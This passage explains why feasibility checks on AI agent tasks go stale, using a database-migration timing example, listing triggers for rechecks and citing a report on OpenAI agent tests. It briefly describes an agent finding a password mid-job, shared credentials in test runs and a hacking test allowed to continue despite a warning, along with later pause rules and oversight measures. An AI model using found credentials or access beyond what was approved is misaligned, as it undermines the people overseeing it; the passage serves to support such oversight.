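A feasibility check applies to the conditions when it was run. Suppose approvals in the database migration take 4 minutes each, so the job needs 468 minutes and has 12 minutes of slack. Heavy use of the old server then slows each table's migration from 25 minutes to 27. After six tables, the agent has used 246 minutes. The other six will also take 246 minutes, but only 234 remain.

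A new check at this point would reveal the problem almost four hours before the deadline, while there is still time to extend it or drop a table. The original check can also show when to run the new one. Twelve minutes of slack across 12 tables allows one extra minute for each, so the agent's control program could request a new check as soon as a migration takes more than 26 minutes.

Other events should trigger a new check too:

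- The agent's account gains or loses a permission.
- An approver, a tool or an outside service becomes slower or unavailable.
- Somebody changes the deadline, the budget or a rule.
- The team replaces the agent's model or control program.
- The agent meets an error that the witness plan didn't allow for.

An answer also becomes less reliable with age, because people won't notice every change. If a plan depends on ten conditions and each independently has a 1% chance of changing in any week, there is a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) that at least one has changed after four weeks. An "infeasible" answer can go out of date too, for example when the only approver returns from holiday.

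The agent can change the conditions itself. For example, if it finds a password halfway through a job, it has options that nobody considered when they approved the job. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the July test. Alabi argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent acquires new capabilities. After each such change, people should reassess what the model can do, which tools it can use and whether it should continue.

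OpenAI similarly says that a company can't establish security guarantees just once. Gaps often open through a combination of seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Security repairs can also block a task. Before OpenAI resumed its tests in July, it removed the shared credentials from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make to the package service. Any task whose witness plan relied on that access would have needed a new check.

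A check is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on the result. In June, OpenAI staff let the hacking test continue despite a warning. The company now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A similar default, pausing the task, would suit a running task whose feasibility has become undetermined, at least if the agent could do serious harm. But pausing uses up time. A half-hour pause would exceed the migration's 12 minutes of slack, so whoever orders it may also have to extend the deadline.
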